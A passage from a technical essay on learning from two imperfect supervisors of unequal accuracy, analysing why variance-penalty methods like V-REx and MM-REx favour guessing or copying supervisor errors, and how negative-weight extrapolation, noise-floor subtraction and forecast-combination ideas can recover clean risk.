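By the weight formula, A's weight becomes negative once $\beta$ passes 20, but the student remains correct until 100 because its mistakes raise the risk more against A, the more accurate supervisor. One extra point of true error adds 0.6 points to the risk against A and 0.4 to the risk against B. At $\beta = 100$ the weights, scaled to add to one, are −2 on A and 3 on B, so the two effects cancel (−2 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.4 = 0), and any stronger penalty rewards mistakes.

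For $m$ supervisors with an average error rate $\bar e$, the variance of the risks is $(1-2r)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(e)$, and once the penalty is strong enough to matter the optimum satisfies

$$1 - 2r = \frac{m(1-2\bar e)}{4\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(e)}.$$

Adding more supervisors at different levels of accuracy therefore does not solve the problem. Penalizing the standard deviation, as Xie and colleagues proposed, makes the change abrupt. With A and B, the best student is always right when the penalty coefficient $\lambda$ is below 5 and guesses when it is above 5.

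Neural networks usually train on log loss, which depends on how confident the student is. In that case the penalty attacks the student's confidence first. If the student gives probability $p$ to the correct answer, the gap between its risks is

$$R_B - R_A = 0.1\,\log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

which is zero only at $p = 0.5$. The table compares the optimum for a student scored on its mistakes with the optimum for a student scored by log loss.

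| β | True error, counting mistakes | Probability of the correct answer, log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 75% |
| 100 | 0% | 62% |
| 200 | 25% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 45% | 52% |
| 10,000 | 49.5% | 50.2% |

Under log loss, the correct answer remains slightly more likely than the wrong one at any finite $\beta$. A student that always gave its most likely answer would therefore still be right with unlimited data, but with limited data, sampling noise could easily erase a preference of 50.2% to 49.8%. The penalty does less harm here than when the loss counts mistakes, but it still does nothing to favour the correct answer and weakens the evidence for it.

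Delaying the penalty, which helped on Colored MNIST, does not help here. A student that has learned the task under a weak penalty has the largest possible gap when the penalty rises, and the strong penalty then pushes it back towards guessing, as it did at the start of training.

### MM-REx and the choice between two imaginary supervisors

MM-REx trains against the worst permitted combination of A and B. If the lowest permitted weight, $\lambda_{\min}$, is −2, the extreme combinations are these:

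| Weight on A | Weight on B | Error rate of the combination | Student's risk against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2 | 0% | $r$ |
| −2 | 3 | 50% | 0.5 |

The weights 3 and −2 give a perfect supervisor, and the student's risk against it is exactly the student's true error, $r$. If training minimized this risk, the student would learn the task. The reversed weights give a supervisor that flips a coin, and every student has a risk of 0.5 against it. MM-REx takes the larger of the two risks. Any student that does better than guessing has $r$ below 0.5, so MM-REx selects the coin-flipping supervisor.

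The perfect supervisor is thus in the set that MM-REx covers, but it has no influence on a student with a true error below 50%. The objective is 0.5 for all such students, so it does not distinguish a perfect student from a poor one. With $\lambda_{\min}$ at −3, the adversary's choice has an error rate of 60%, and the objective becomes $0.6 - 0.2r$ for students that do better than guessing, so it falls as the student's true error rises to 50%.

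An adversary is useful if the student might meet any of the combinations after training, but the student won't meet a combination of supervisors. The supervisors are there only to convey the correct answers. A less accurate combination conveys them less well, so a method that prepares the student for the worst supervisor in its set prepares it for the one it can learn least from.

No published experiment appears to have applied V-REx or MM-REx to supervisors of graded accuracy, but there is evidence from group DRO, which is MM-REx without negative weights. *Focus on the Common Good* (2021) tested group DRO on two groups of 450 examples and one of 100, with 20% of the labels flipped in one of the large groups. The model could not memorise the wrong labels, so its loss stayed higher on that group than on the others, and group DRO ended up training on the noisy group alone. The paper's own method,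 which takes into account how the groups affect one another, avoided this, and its learned parameters had a variance of 0.32 across six runs, against 1.88 for group DRO. The same pattern appeared with handwritten digits and a larger network. Negative weights would have made the problem worse, because they would have trained the model against the cleaner groups, which group DRO can at worst ignore.

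### A student that can tell the supervisors apart

So far the student has given one answer to each question regardless of who labelled it. In practice it may be able to infer the labeller, because supervisors often handle different kinds of questions or leave traces such as a writing style. It can then have one true error, $r_A$, on A's items and another, $r_B$, on B's. Its risks are $0.2 + 0.6r_A$ and $0.3 + 0.4r_B$, which are equal if it answers all of B's items correctly and gets one in six of A's wrong. Under V-REx, the student starts making errors on A's items once $\beta$ exceeds 20, where A's weight becomes negative. Its average true error stays below about 8%, much less than with guessing, but ERM would have produced no errors.

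If some of the mistakes are systematic, the student can equalise the risks with a lower total risk by copying those mistakes. Suppose B errs at random on 20% of items and on another 10% because of a recognisable habit, such as preferring the longer answer. A student that reproduces this habit on B's items, and is otherwise always right, has a risk of 0.2 against both supervisors. Even under ERM it scores better than a student that is always right, because its total risk is 0.4 rather than 0.5. V-REx with $\beta = 100$ widens that advantage from 0.1 to 0.35, since the copying student incurs no penalty and the correct one does. In the extreme case, the student predicts every mistake of both supervisors and has zero risk against each.

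The REx paper derives a similar result for its simple causal model, in which $X_1$ causes $Y$ with strength $w$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$ with strength $v$. We can read $Y$ as a supervisor's label, the noise in $Y$ as the supervisor's error, and $X_2$ as a trace that the label leaves in the data, such as a comment that a rater writes after choosing an answer. For a student that predicts $aX_1 + bX_2$, the expected squared error is

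$$\big(a + w(bv-1)\big)^2\sigma_1^2 + (bv-1)^2\sigma_Y^2 + b^2\sigma_2^2,$$

where $\sigma_1^2$, $\sigma_Y^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ are the variances of the noise in the three variables. The earlier derivation varied only $\sigma_2^2$. If only $\sigma_Y^2$ varies instead, as it does between supervisors of unequal accuracy, equal risks require $bv = 1$. The smallest error then comes with $a = 0$. This is the anticausal predictor: it ignores the cause and reads the label, with the supervisor's mistake included, off the label's effect.

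V-REx can rank the anticausal predictor higher even if it fits the labels worse in every environment. Let $w$ and $v$ be 1, let the noise in $Y$ have variances of 1 and 4 in two environments, and let the noise in $X_2$ have a variance of 9. The causal predictor has risks of 1 and 4, and the anticausal predictor has a risk of 9 in both. V-REx ranks the anticausal predictor higher when $\beta$ exceeds about 6.

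*Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) reaches the same conclusion about unequal noise in the target, and adds that if $\sigma_2^2$ also changes, no student of this form has equal risks. It still defends wanting equal risks, because the causal predictor's risk grows without limit as the noise in $Y$ does, while the anticausal predictor's risk stays fixed. The anticausal predictor is therefore a better choice for someone who needs stable performance in new environments. This defence does not apply to supervisors, because performance here means agreement with their labels, and a student that tracks a bad supervisor's errors has stable risk but a high true error.

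The REx researchers tested this on simulated tasks from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). They measured the mean squared error of the student's coefficients separately for the causes of $Y$ and for its effects, whose coefficients should be zero. The table gives the results for tasks in which the student sees causes and effects as separate inputs and no hidden variable interferes. The last column gives the results when the researchers tried to correct for noise by subtracting the variance of $Y$ from each risk.

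| What varies between environments | Coefficients on | IRM | REx | REx, variance of $Y$ subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the effects | Causes | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.816 |
| Noise in the effects | Effects | 0.001 | 0.008 | 1.417 |
| Noise in the target | Causes | 0.005 | 0.039 | 0.771 |
| Noise in the target | Effects | 0.103 | 19.152 | 1.036 |

REx is nearly as good as IRM when the noise in the effects varies. When the noise in the target varies, REx's mean squared error on the effects is 19, almost 190 times IRM's, which means that coefficients that should be zero have a typical size of more than 4. In a version where each input mixes causes and effects, the errors are 0.04 for IRM and 7.8 for REx.

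IRM would not necessarily help a student of A and B, however. A single classifier can satisfy IRM if the average of $Y$ given its causes is the same in every environment. Random wrong answers to yes-or-no questions change this average, unlike noise that is as often positive as negative. When the correct answer is yes, A says yes 80% of the time and B 70%, so a student with the right confidence for A is overconfident for B. With log loss, the only confidence that satisfies IRM's penalty exactly for both is 50%. In the REx paper's three-input example, IRM, like REx, would also predict 50% for the kind of input on which the environments' labels differ.

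### Subtracting the noise floor

Since the trouble comes from unequal noise floors, an obvious repair is to subtract each supervisor's floor before comparing risks. The excess risk against supervisor $k$ is

$$R_k - e_k = (1-2e_k)\,r,$$

which is $0.6r$ for A and $0.4r$ for B. A student that is always right now has an excess risk of zero against both. The V-REx objective becomes $r + 0.01\beta r^2$, which is smallest at $r = 0$ however strong the penalty.

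The subtraction also moves the negative weight to B, the worse supervisor. A student that still makes mistakes has a higher excess risk against A, because A's labels reveal more of those mistakes. With a true error of 25% and $\beta = 100$, the excess risks are 0.15 against A and 0.10 against B, and the weights are 3.5 on A and −1.5 on B. The student therefore moves along the quality axis from B towards A and past it. This extrapolation fades as the student improves, because both excess risks shrink towards zero.

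Arjovsky and colleagues mention such baselines as a way to stop noisy environments from dominating a worst-case objective. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) develops the idea in full. It defines regret as a model's risk minus the lowest risk that any available model achieves on the same distribution. In the paper's example, one source of data always gives 0.1 and another gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. The task is to estimate the mean, and the only estimates available are 0.3 and 0.6. The squared errors are as follows.

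| Estimate | Risk, constant source | Risk, noisy source | Worst risk | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

The true means are 0.1 and 0.5, so 0.3 is the better compromise. Minimizing the worst regret selects 0.3, but minimizing the worst risk selects 0.6 because the noisy source dominates. With its variance penalty, V-REx also selects 0.6 once $\beta$ exceeds about 12.

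To subtract the floors, we have to know them. Agarwal and Zhang estimate each distribution's floor by fitting a model to that distribution alone. *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) describes this as running ERM once per distribution and centring the worst-case objective on the results. Zhang, Bai and colleagues developed a faster algorithm that estimates the floors as it runs, and showed that the bias from imperfect estimates remains under control, in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023).

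This works without any correct labels if supervisors err at random, but fails if they err systematically. With enough data, a student trained only on A's labels learns the correct answers and then disagrees with A on 20% of new items, which is A's error rate. A student trained on B's labels also learns B's preference for longer answers, so it disagrees with B on only 20% of new items instead of 30%. A and B then appear to have the same floor, and subtracting it leaves the original gap unchanged.

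Agarwal and Zhang give an example in which subtracting such a minimum leads to a worse choice among three models. The first model has a risk of 0 on one distribution and 1 on another, so it is useless as a compromise, but it sets the minimum for the first distribution at zero. The second model has risks of 0.5 and 0.9, and the third has risks of very slightly more than 0.5 and 0.4. Minimizing worst-case regret selects the second model. A student that copies one supervisor perfectly could distort the minimums in the same way.

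If the student cannot identify the labeller, it is safer for the estimated floors to exaggerate how much worse B is than to understate it. Suppose B's error rate is really 10 points higher than A's, but we estimate the difference at 6. The gap in excess risks is then $0.04 - 0.2r$, which is zero when the student's true error $r$ is 20%, and a strong enough penalty drives the student there. If we instead estimate the difference at 14 points, the gap is $-0.04 - 0.2r$, and its size is smallest when the student is always right.

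The REx paper used the variance of $Y$ in each environment as a stand-in for the floor, following earlier work on robust regression, but this correction failed. When the noise in the target varied, the correction reduced the error on the effects from 19.2 to 1.0, still about ten times IRM's, and raised the error on the causes from 0.04 to 0.77. When only the noise in the effects varied, plain REx was almost exact, and the correction made it far less accurate.

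A likely reason is that the variance of $Y$ includes more than noise. In the basic example of Arjovsky and colleagues, $Y$ is $X_1$ plus noise, and both parts have a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The causal predictor's risks are 10 and 20, while the variances of $Y$ are 20 and 40. Subtracting these variances gives risks of −10 and −20, so the gap is the same size but reversed. If only the variance of $X_1$ differed between environments, the subtraction would create a gap where there was none.

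For supervisors who answer yes-or-no questions, this proxy can be completely uninformative. If half of the correct answers are yes, random mistakes still leave half of the labels at yes, so the label variance is 0.25 for A, B and a supervisor who flips coins. If 90% of the correct answers are yes, A says yes 74% of the time and B 66%. The variances are about 0.19 and 0.22, and subtracting them removes only about a third of the gap.

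Checking a sample of each supervisor's labels against correct answers could give a better estimate of the floors. But anyone who has measured the error rates knows which supervisor is better and by how much, and can set the weights directly instead of using a penalty to infer them from the student's risks.

### Supervisors of equal accuracy

Plain V-REx is safe if the correct student already has equal risks across supervisors, which requires the supervisors to be equally accurate. If they also err at random, every student that cannot identify the labeller has equal risks, so the penalty does not change the ideal solution. The label noise in Qiao and Low's experiments was of this kind, so the resistance to memorisation they found came from how the penalty changes the course of training.

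The penalty has more effect when the supervisors have different biases. Suppose A and C are each wrong on 20% of items, A when the worse answer is longer and C when the worse answer sounds more confident, and they are never wrong on the same item. A student that is always right has a risk of 0.2 against each supervisor. A student that copies A has no risk against A and a risk of 0.4 against C. The total is 0.4 in both cases, so ERM with equal weight on the two supervisors scores the two students equally, and any positive $\beta$ gives the correct student the lower loss. This resembles the situation REx was designed for, with each supervisor's bias acting as an unstable cue.

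Equal accuracy makes the penalty safe but does not ensure that the student learns the task. A student that adopts half of A's mistakes and half of C's has a true error of 20%, but its risk against each supervisor is 0.2, the same as a correct student's, so V-REx cannot distinguish the two. A third supervisor with a different bias would separate them, since at least two of the three would then be right on every item, but ERM would follow that majority without a penalty.

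The supervisors' accuracies also have to match closely if the penalty is strong. When a student is scored on its mistakes and A is wrong on 20% of items, the formula above gives the penalty strength at which the correct student stops being the best one. That strength is 440 if the other supervisor errs at random on 25% of items, and 11,800 if it errs on 21%. The REx researchers searched strengths up to 1,000,000 on Colored MNIST, and at that maximum a difference of about 0.1 percentage points would be enough to make another student better. They used log loss, so the comparison is only rough, but few pairs of human raters are likely to match that well.

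If two supervisors have the same error rate, no point on the line through them represents a more accurate supervisor. A and C both have an error rate of 20%, so any weights that add to one, positive or negative, give a combined error rate of 20%.

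## Reversing the sign to compute a better supervisor

Supervisor A has an error rate of 20% and supervisor B has one of 30%, so extending the line from B past A leads to a better supervisor. MM-REx puts the larger weight on B, but anyone who knows that A is better can set fixed weights before training, with the larger one on A.

### The clean-risk identity

Besides adding to one, the weights must cancel the supervisors' errors:

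$$w_A + w_B = 1, \qquad w_A e_A + w_B e_B = 0.$$

The solution is

$$w_A = \frac{e_B}{e_B - e_A}, \qquad w_B = -\frac{e_A}{e_B - e_A},$$

which gives 3 and −2 for error rates of 20% and 30%. With these weights, the student's combined risk is its clean risk, meaning its risk against the correct answers, although nobody has supplied any correct answers.

The identity holds for other losses too, and for questions with more than two options. Suppose that when either supervisor is wrong, the wrong answer comes from the same distribution. The risk against supervisor $k$ is then

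$$R_k = (1-e_k)\,R_{\text{clean}} + e_k\,R_{\text{wrong}},$$

where $R_{\text{wrong}}$ is the student's risk against those wrong answers. The two conditions on the weights remove $R_{\text{wrong}}$ and leave $R_{\text{clean}}$. The error rates may even vary from question to question, as long as B errs 1.5 times as often as A on each of them, because the weights depend only on the ratio of the two rates.

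In terms of the quality axis, the combination is A + γ(A − B), with an extrapolation coefficient of

$$\gamma = \frac{e_A}{e_B - e_A}.$$

This is A's error rate divided by the improvement from B to A, which is 20/10 = 2 here.

If the errors are random, this calculation usually gains nothing, because a student trained on enough of A's labels already gives the right answer, and extrapolation only makes it more confident. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* by Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013) describes training on the noisy labels as typically enough when each question has one definite answer, both answers are equally likely to be flipped, and we judge the student by its error rate. Noise then only increases the amount of data needed.

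Outside these conditions, random errors can change the student's answer even when they are rare. Suppose 60% of experts would answer yes to some question. A supervisor asks one expert at random and reports 30% of the yeses as no, but never reports a no as yes. Only 42% of the labels are then yes, so the student learns to answer no. If a second supervisor misreports 45% of the yeses, 33% of its labels are yes, and weighting the first supervisor by 3 and the second by −2 recovers the true share (3 × 42% − 2 × 33% = 60%).

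### When both supervisors teach the wrong answer

Extrapolation matters more when the supervisors share a misconception. Suppose one fifth of the questions concern popular myths, such as the belief that lightning never strikes the same place twice. On these questions, A repeats the myth 60% of the time and B 80%. Both always answer the other questions correctly.

| | Error on disputed questions | Error on other questions | Error overall |
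|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor A | 60% | 0% | 12% |
| Supervisor B | 80% | 0% | 16% |
| Student trained on A's labels, or on any mixture | 100% | 0% | 20% |
| Student trained with weights 4 and −3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The student in the third row always gives the most likely answer. On disputed questions that answer is the myth, so the student does worse than A, who gets 40% of them right. More data doesn't help, and neither does mixing the two supervisors, because every mixture gives the myth between 60% and 80% of the time.

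The formula gives weights of 4 and −3. On disputed questions, the correct answer has a total weight of 4 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.2 = 1, and the myth has 4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = 0. On the other questions, both supervisors give the correct answer and its weight is 4 − 3 = 1, so we don't need to know which questions are disputed. We don't need the error rates on those disputed questions either, because the overall rates of 12% and 16% have the same ratio and give the same weights. Errors outside the shared rule would change this ratio.

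A student that only has to choose the right answer needs the right direction and a minimum distance, not an exact one. Each unit of γ lowers the combined error on disputed questions by 20 points from A's 60%, so the correct answer becomes the more likely one once γ passes 0.5, where the weights are 1.5 and −0.5. The formula's γ of 3 is well beyond that point. The exact weights are needed only if the student must also have the right confidence.

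### Correcting the labels of a single supervisor

Researchers who work on noisy labels have used the same subtraction for years. Natarajan, Tewari and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, applied it to a single set of labels with known error rates. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) gives their formula for yes-or-no questions. If each answer has the same probability $e$ of being flipped, the loss for a label $y$ becomes

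$$\tilde\ell(t, y) = \frac{(1-e)\,\ell(t,y) - e\,\ell(t,-y)}{1-2e},$$

where $t$ is the student's prediction and $-y$ is the opposite label. Averaged over the flips, this equals the loss against the correct answer. For A, with an error rate of 20%, the label gets a weight of 4/3 and its opposite a weight of −1/3.

These are the weights in the clean-risk identity for A and for an imaginary supervisor who always says the opposite of A. That supervisor has an error rate of 80%, and 0.8/0.6 is 4/3. The correction worked well in a test with random errors, where Natarajan and colleagues report over 88% accuracy on a synthetic data set with 40% of the labels corrupted.

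Reversing A's labels would not help with the myths. Someone who knows only that A errs on 12% of questions would use weights of about 1.16 and −0.16, which raise the myth's share on disputed questions from 60% to 63%. The correction treats A's errors as equally likely everywhere, so it strengthens whichever answer A gives more often. More generally, *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) shows that when both answers are equally likely to be flipped and the loss counts mistakes, the corrected loss is the original one rescaled and shifted, so the same student minimizes both. A real second supervisor adds information that A's reversed labels cannot, because B repeats the myth more often than A does, and this difference appears only on the disputed questions.

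### Learning from two unlabelled piles

Two collections of unlabeled examples can replace the labels. Suppose 80% of the messages in one pile are spam and 70% in another. If spam has the same distribution in both piles, and so does legitimate mail, then three times the first pile's distribution minus twice the second's gives the distribution of spam. Eight times the second minus seven times the first gives the distribution of legitimate mail.

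*On the Minimal Supervision for Training Any Binary Classifier* (Lu, Niu and colleagues, 2018) turned this into a training method for any model and any loss. It proves that one unlabelled pile is not enough to estimate a classifier's risk without bias, but that two are enough if their shares of positive examples differ. The experimenter must supply the share of positives in each pile and in the population on which the classifier will be used. In experiments on four image collections, with shares of 90% and 10%, the method performed comparably in most cases to training on the same amount of fully labelled data. With shares of 80% and 20%, it did slightly worse, but still better than training on a tenth of the labels. *Self Iterative Label Refinement via Robust Unlabeled Learning* (2025) applies the same signed formula to collections of text.

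Each of these piles was mostly one class, and the two classes were different. A and B resemble the harder case of 80% and 70%, where both sources favor the same class and only the difference between them provides the extra information.

### Finding where to stop without known error rates

Both methods require error rates or class shares that are often unavailable. Blanchard and colleagues faced this problem when they wanted to train a classifier to tell neutrons from gamma rays in detectors for nuclear materials. Every sample mixes the two in unknown proportions, because neutron sources also emit gamma rays and background radiation adds neutrons to every gamma-ray sample.

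Their solution is to subtract as much of one sample from the other as possible while the remainder is still a valid probability distribution. If $F$ and $H$ are the two distributions, the largest share of $H$ that $F$ can contain, $\kappa^*$, is the lowest value of the ratio $F/H$ anywhere. Katz-Samuels, Blanchard and Scott (2017), in *Decontamination of Mutual Contamination Models*, call what remains the residue:

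$$\frac{F - \kappa^* H}{1-\kappa^*}.$$

The rule can also be applied to the labels of A and B, when both err at random.

| | Share of A's labels | Share of B's labels | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 80% | 70% | 1.14 |
| Wrong answer | 20% | 30% | 0.67 |

The lowest ratio is 2/3, and the residue is 3A − 2B. To find this ratio, we only need to compare how often A and B give each answer to each kind of question, so we don't need to know which answer is correct. In the myth example, the ratio is 0.75 for the myth, 2 for the correct answer to a disputed question, and 1 for all other answers, so the lowest ratio is 0.75 and the weights are 4 and −3.

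The rule relies on an assumption, because many smaller subtractions also leave a valid distribution. With γ = 1, for example, combining A and B gives a supervisor with a 10% error rate, and we cannot tell from the labels that this supervisor is not the truth. Katz-Samuels and colleagues prove that in such cases infinitely many explanations fit the observed mixtures. To select one, both their paper and the one by Blanchard and colleagues assume irreducibility, which means that the distribution we want contains no share of the distribution we subtract. For supervisors, this requires B to give some answers that are never correct.

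The assumption fails if every question is ambiguous. Suppose one well-informed person in ten would give the minority answer to any question, and we want the student to learn this. With their random errors, A gives the minority answer 26% of the time and B 34%. The lowest ratio is then 0.76 instead of 0.67, so the weights are 4.25 and −3.25. These remove the minority answer, while weights of 3 and −2 would correctly leave it at 10%. Including one kind of question with a clear answer prevents this mistake, because the ratio for its wrong answer is 0.67, which limits the weights to 3 and −2.

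Blanchard and colleagues defend the assumption with a theorem about rules for separating two mixtures. A rule must give the irreducible solution, which attributes the most noise to the data, if it works for every pair of different distributions, treats the two symmetrically, responds continuously to changes in the amount of contamination, and recovers the same pure distributions after a little mixing. The theorem makes this solution a reasonable default, but it doesn't show that the correct answers lie at that point in any particular case.

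Estimating the lowest ratio is also difficult. *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (2014) makes a similar estimate for a single supervisor by fitting a model to the noisy labels and taking the lowest probability of a label on any example as an error rate. This would work for A's random errors but not for the myths, because A is always right on most questions and the estimated error rate would be zero. With two supervisors, the main risk is limited data. The lowest of many noisy ratios tends to be too low, so we tend to subtract too little. If we estimate the ratio for A and B at 0.6 instead of 0.67, the weights are 2.5 and −1.5, and the combined error rate is 5%, which is still much better than A's 20%.

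### The cost in labels

Large weights of opposite sign amplify noise. Suppose A and B label separate random samples of the same size, and the student's measured risk has the same variance on each. The variance of the combination is then $w_A^2 + w_B^2$ times the variance on A's sample alone.

| Error rate of A | Error rate of B | Weights | Variance relative to A alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 2 and −1 | 5 |
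| 20% | 30% | 3 and −2 | 13 |
| 20% | 25% | 5 and −4 | 41 |
| 20% | 22% | 11 and −10 | 221 |

With weights of 3 and −2, we need 13 times as many labels from each supervisor to measure the clean risk as precisely as we can measure the risk against A with A's labels. If the error rates are 20% and 22%, we need 221 times as many. So a much worse supervisor is more useful for extrapolation than a slightly worse one, as long as both make the same kinds of mistakes. Lu and colleagues found a similar dependence for unlabelled piles. Their bound on the classifier's excess risk is inversely proportional to the difference between the shares.

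Extrapolation also strengthens the signal, which partly offsets the added noise. For random errors, A's labels favour the right answer by 60 percentage points and the combination favours it by 100. Even with this stronger signal, the combination needs about five times as many labels from each supervisor as would be needed from A alone to identify the right answer equally reliably. The extra labels are not worth collecting when A's labels would eventually have been enough.

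On the disputed questions, by contrast, no number of A's labels would be enough. With weights of 4 and −3, about 85 labels from each supervisor on one kind of question are enough to favour the correct answer about 98% of the time. If the myths fall into a few broad kinds, the total number of labels is manageable. But if the student cannot learn about one myth from another, each myth needs its own 85 labels from each supervisor.

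Having both supervisors label the same questions reduces the variance. Some questions are hard for the student no matter who labels them, and this shared variation partly cancels in the subtraction. If the student's losses on A's and B's labels have a correlation of 0.5 across questions, the variance for weights of 3 and −2 is 7 times that of A alone instead of 13 times.

### Misjudging the error rates

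The weights also depend on estimates that may be wrong. Suppose we know that A's error rate is 20% but misjudge B's, which is really 30%.

| Assumed error rate of B | Weights | Actual error rate of the combination |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5 and −4 | −20% |
| 30% | 3 and −2 | 0% |
| 35% | 2.33 and −1.33 | 6.7% |

If we underestimate how good B is, we extrapolate too little, but the combination is still better than A. Its variance is about 7 times that of A alone, compared with 41 times if we overestimate B and extrapolate too far. It is therefore safer to exaggerate the difference between the supervisors, as with estimated noise floors.

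With enough labels, we can detect when we have extrapolated too far, even without knowing the correct answers. A combined error rate of −20%, for example, means that some answers have negative probability, which we can see in the combined frequencies. We can't detect stopping short this way, because the probabilities are all valid. The worst mistake is to misjudge which supervisor is more accurate. If A errs on 20% of questions and B on 30%, but we believe the reverse, we give A a weight of −2 and B a weight of 3, and the combined labels are no better than coin flips.

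Lu and colleagues found that training with the wrong class shares for their unlabelled sets had almost no effect. The true shares were 70% and 30%, and the values used in training were up to 20% too high or too low. On handwritten digits, the error stayed between 4.19% and 4.25%.

This is less reassuring for supervisors than it appears. The experiments used a symmetric loss, meaning that the losses for an answer and its opposite always add to one. With this loss and evenly balanced classes, the method reduces to telling the two piles apart with equal positive weights, and the assumed shares only rescale the objective. The digits were almost evenly balanced, so the test could hardly have detected a problem.

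### Objectives that fall without limit

A negative weight causes a further problem with log loss, also known as cross-entropy. If the student gives a label a probability of $p$, its loss is $-\log p$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. Multiplied by a negative weight, this becomes an unlimited reward. Suppose A answers yes to a question and B answers no. With weights of 3 and −2, the objective for this question is

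$$-3\log p + 2\log(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the student's probability of yes. As $p$ approaches one, the first term goes to zero and the second to minus infinity.

If the weights are exact, this cannot happen on average over many similar questions, because the total weight of the wrong answer is zero. But a large network can memorise individual questions. It then learns A's answer to every question, with ever greater confidence where A and B disagree. Because it reproduces A's labels, its true error on those questions is 20%, and the extrapolation gives no improvement over A.

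If the supervisors label different questions, memorisation does more damage, because the only label on each of B's questions has a negative weight. The network therefore learns to give the opposite of B's answer, which is wrong 70% of the time.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) observed this kind of failure in *Mitigating Overfitting in Supervised Classification from Two Unlabeled Datasets*. They trained networks to tell even digits from odd ones from two unlabelled piles, using the signed formula. The measured risk on the training data fell below zero, which is impossible for a true risk, and accuracy on new data began to fall at about the same time. The same happened across data sets, network designs, losses and training algorithms. Common remedies for memorisation, such as weight decay and dropout, did not prevent it.

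Their solution relies on certain parts of the objective being estimates of quantities that cannot be negative, such as the risk on all truly positive examples. When one of these parts falls below zero, the method replaces it with zero, its absolute value, or a negative multiple of itself, so that training stops lowering it or pushes it back up. Replacing it with zero extends a correction that Kiryo and colleagues proposed in 2017 for learning from positive and unlabelled examples. The table gives the results for a five-layer network on even and odd digits, with shares of 60% and 40%.

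| Correction when a part of the risk is negative | Final accuracy | Drop from the best accuracy during training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.7 points |
| Absolute value | 78.5% | 11.7 points |
| Zero | 88.1% | 3.4 points |
| Negative multiple | 90.3% | 1.1 points |

Without a correction, the network reached about 91% accuracy during training but ended close to chance. A linear model, which has little capacity to memorise, reached about 87% with or without a correction. The negative weights therefore harmed only the more flexible model. For A and B, the equivalent correction is to replace $3R_A - 2R_B$ with its absolute value, or with zero, whenever it is negative on a training batch.

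Another solution is to combine the labels before training. We estimate how often each supervisor answers yes to each kind of question, compute three times A's frequency minus twice B's, and clip the result to between 0% and 100%. The student then trains on these combined labels with ordinary log loss, which has no negative weights and so cannot fall without limit.

Extrapolation can improve on A only if we average over similar questions before clipping. If we combine and clip the labels question by question, we always get A's label back. A yes from A and a no from B give 3 × 1 − 2 × 0 = 3, which we clip to 1, and a no from A and a yes from B give 3 × 0 − 2 × 1 = −2, which we clip to 0. When the supervisors agree, the result is the label they share.

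Squared error avoids the unlimited fall in a different way. If both supervisors label the same question with numbers $a$ and $b$ and the student predicts $f$, then

$$3(f-a)^2 - 2(f-b)^2 = (f - (3a-2b))^2 + \text{constant}.$$

The weights add to one, so the objective has the same shape as an ordinary squared error, with a single minimum at $3a - 2b$. The loss therefore cannot fall without limit, but a network that memorises each question separately still ends up on A's side of every disagreement.

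### Negative weights from correlated errors

Economists and statisticians who combine forecasts arrived at negative weights by another route. Bates and Granger studied in 1969 how to combine two forecasts whose errors average zero. If the errors have standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ and a correlation of $\rho$, the combination with the lowest variance has a weight on A of

$$w_A = \frac{\sigma_B^2 - \rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B},$$

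and B gets the rest. B's weight is negative whenever $\rho$ exceeds $\sigma_A/\sigma_B$. With standard deviations of 1 and 2 and a correlation of 0.8, the weights are 1.33 and −0.33. The variance of the combined error is 0.8, compared with 1 for the better forecaster alone.

The worse forecast helps because it exaggerates the better forecaster's mistakes. When B's forecast is higher than A's, A's is usually too high as well, so we move A's forecast away from B's by a third of the gap. The correlation matters more than B's accuracy. If the correlation were 0.5, B's weight would be zero even though B would be just as accurate as before.

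The forecasting formula uses its weights to reduce the variance of errors that already average zero, whereas the clean-risk identity uses them to remove a systematic error, which increases the variance. The two calculations coincide when the errors are perfectly correlated. If B's error is always 1.5 times A's, the forecasting formula gives weights of 3 on A and −2 on B, and the combined error is zero.

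In practice, forecasters often avoid such weights. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, reports that estimates of the best weights tend to have large errors because the correlations are hard to estimate. Bates and Granger themselves suggested ignoring the correlations and weighting each forecast by its past accuracy, and later comparisons found that this worked better. These weights are always positive, so they never extrapolate.

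In the example above, if the true correlation is 0.8, weights based on accuracy alone (0.8 and 0.2) give a combined variance of 1.31, which is worse than using A by itself. But if we assume a correlation of 0.8 and it is really 0.5, the weights of 1.33 and −0.33 give a variance of 1.33, which is about as bad. Those weights beat A alone only if the true correlation is above about 0.69.

The classic example of successful forecast combination did not involve extrapolation either. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) revisits Bates and Granger's example, in which two methods predicted monthly airline traffic in 1953. The average of the two forecasts had a mean squared error of 150, compared with 188 for the better method. The average's errors were also predictable, since a positive error one month tended to be followed by another the next. Subtracting half of the previous month's error reduced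 the mean squared error to 103, a larger improvement than averaging had produced.

Forecasters can make such corrections because they eventually learn what happened, so they can compute past errors and estimate the weights by regression, as Granger and Ramanathan proposed in 1984. People who train a student on imperfect supervisors usually have no record of past errors. Li and Cai, who apply the forecasting formula to weak supervisors, prove that unlabelled data cannot replace this record. Disagreements between supervisors show how their errors differ but not the error they share, and the best weights depend on both. In one of their examples, two supervisors give the same answers in two possible worlds, but the best weights are 5/8 and 3/8 in one world and 3/8 and 5/8 in the other.

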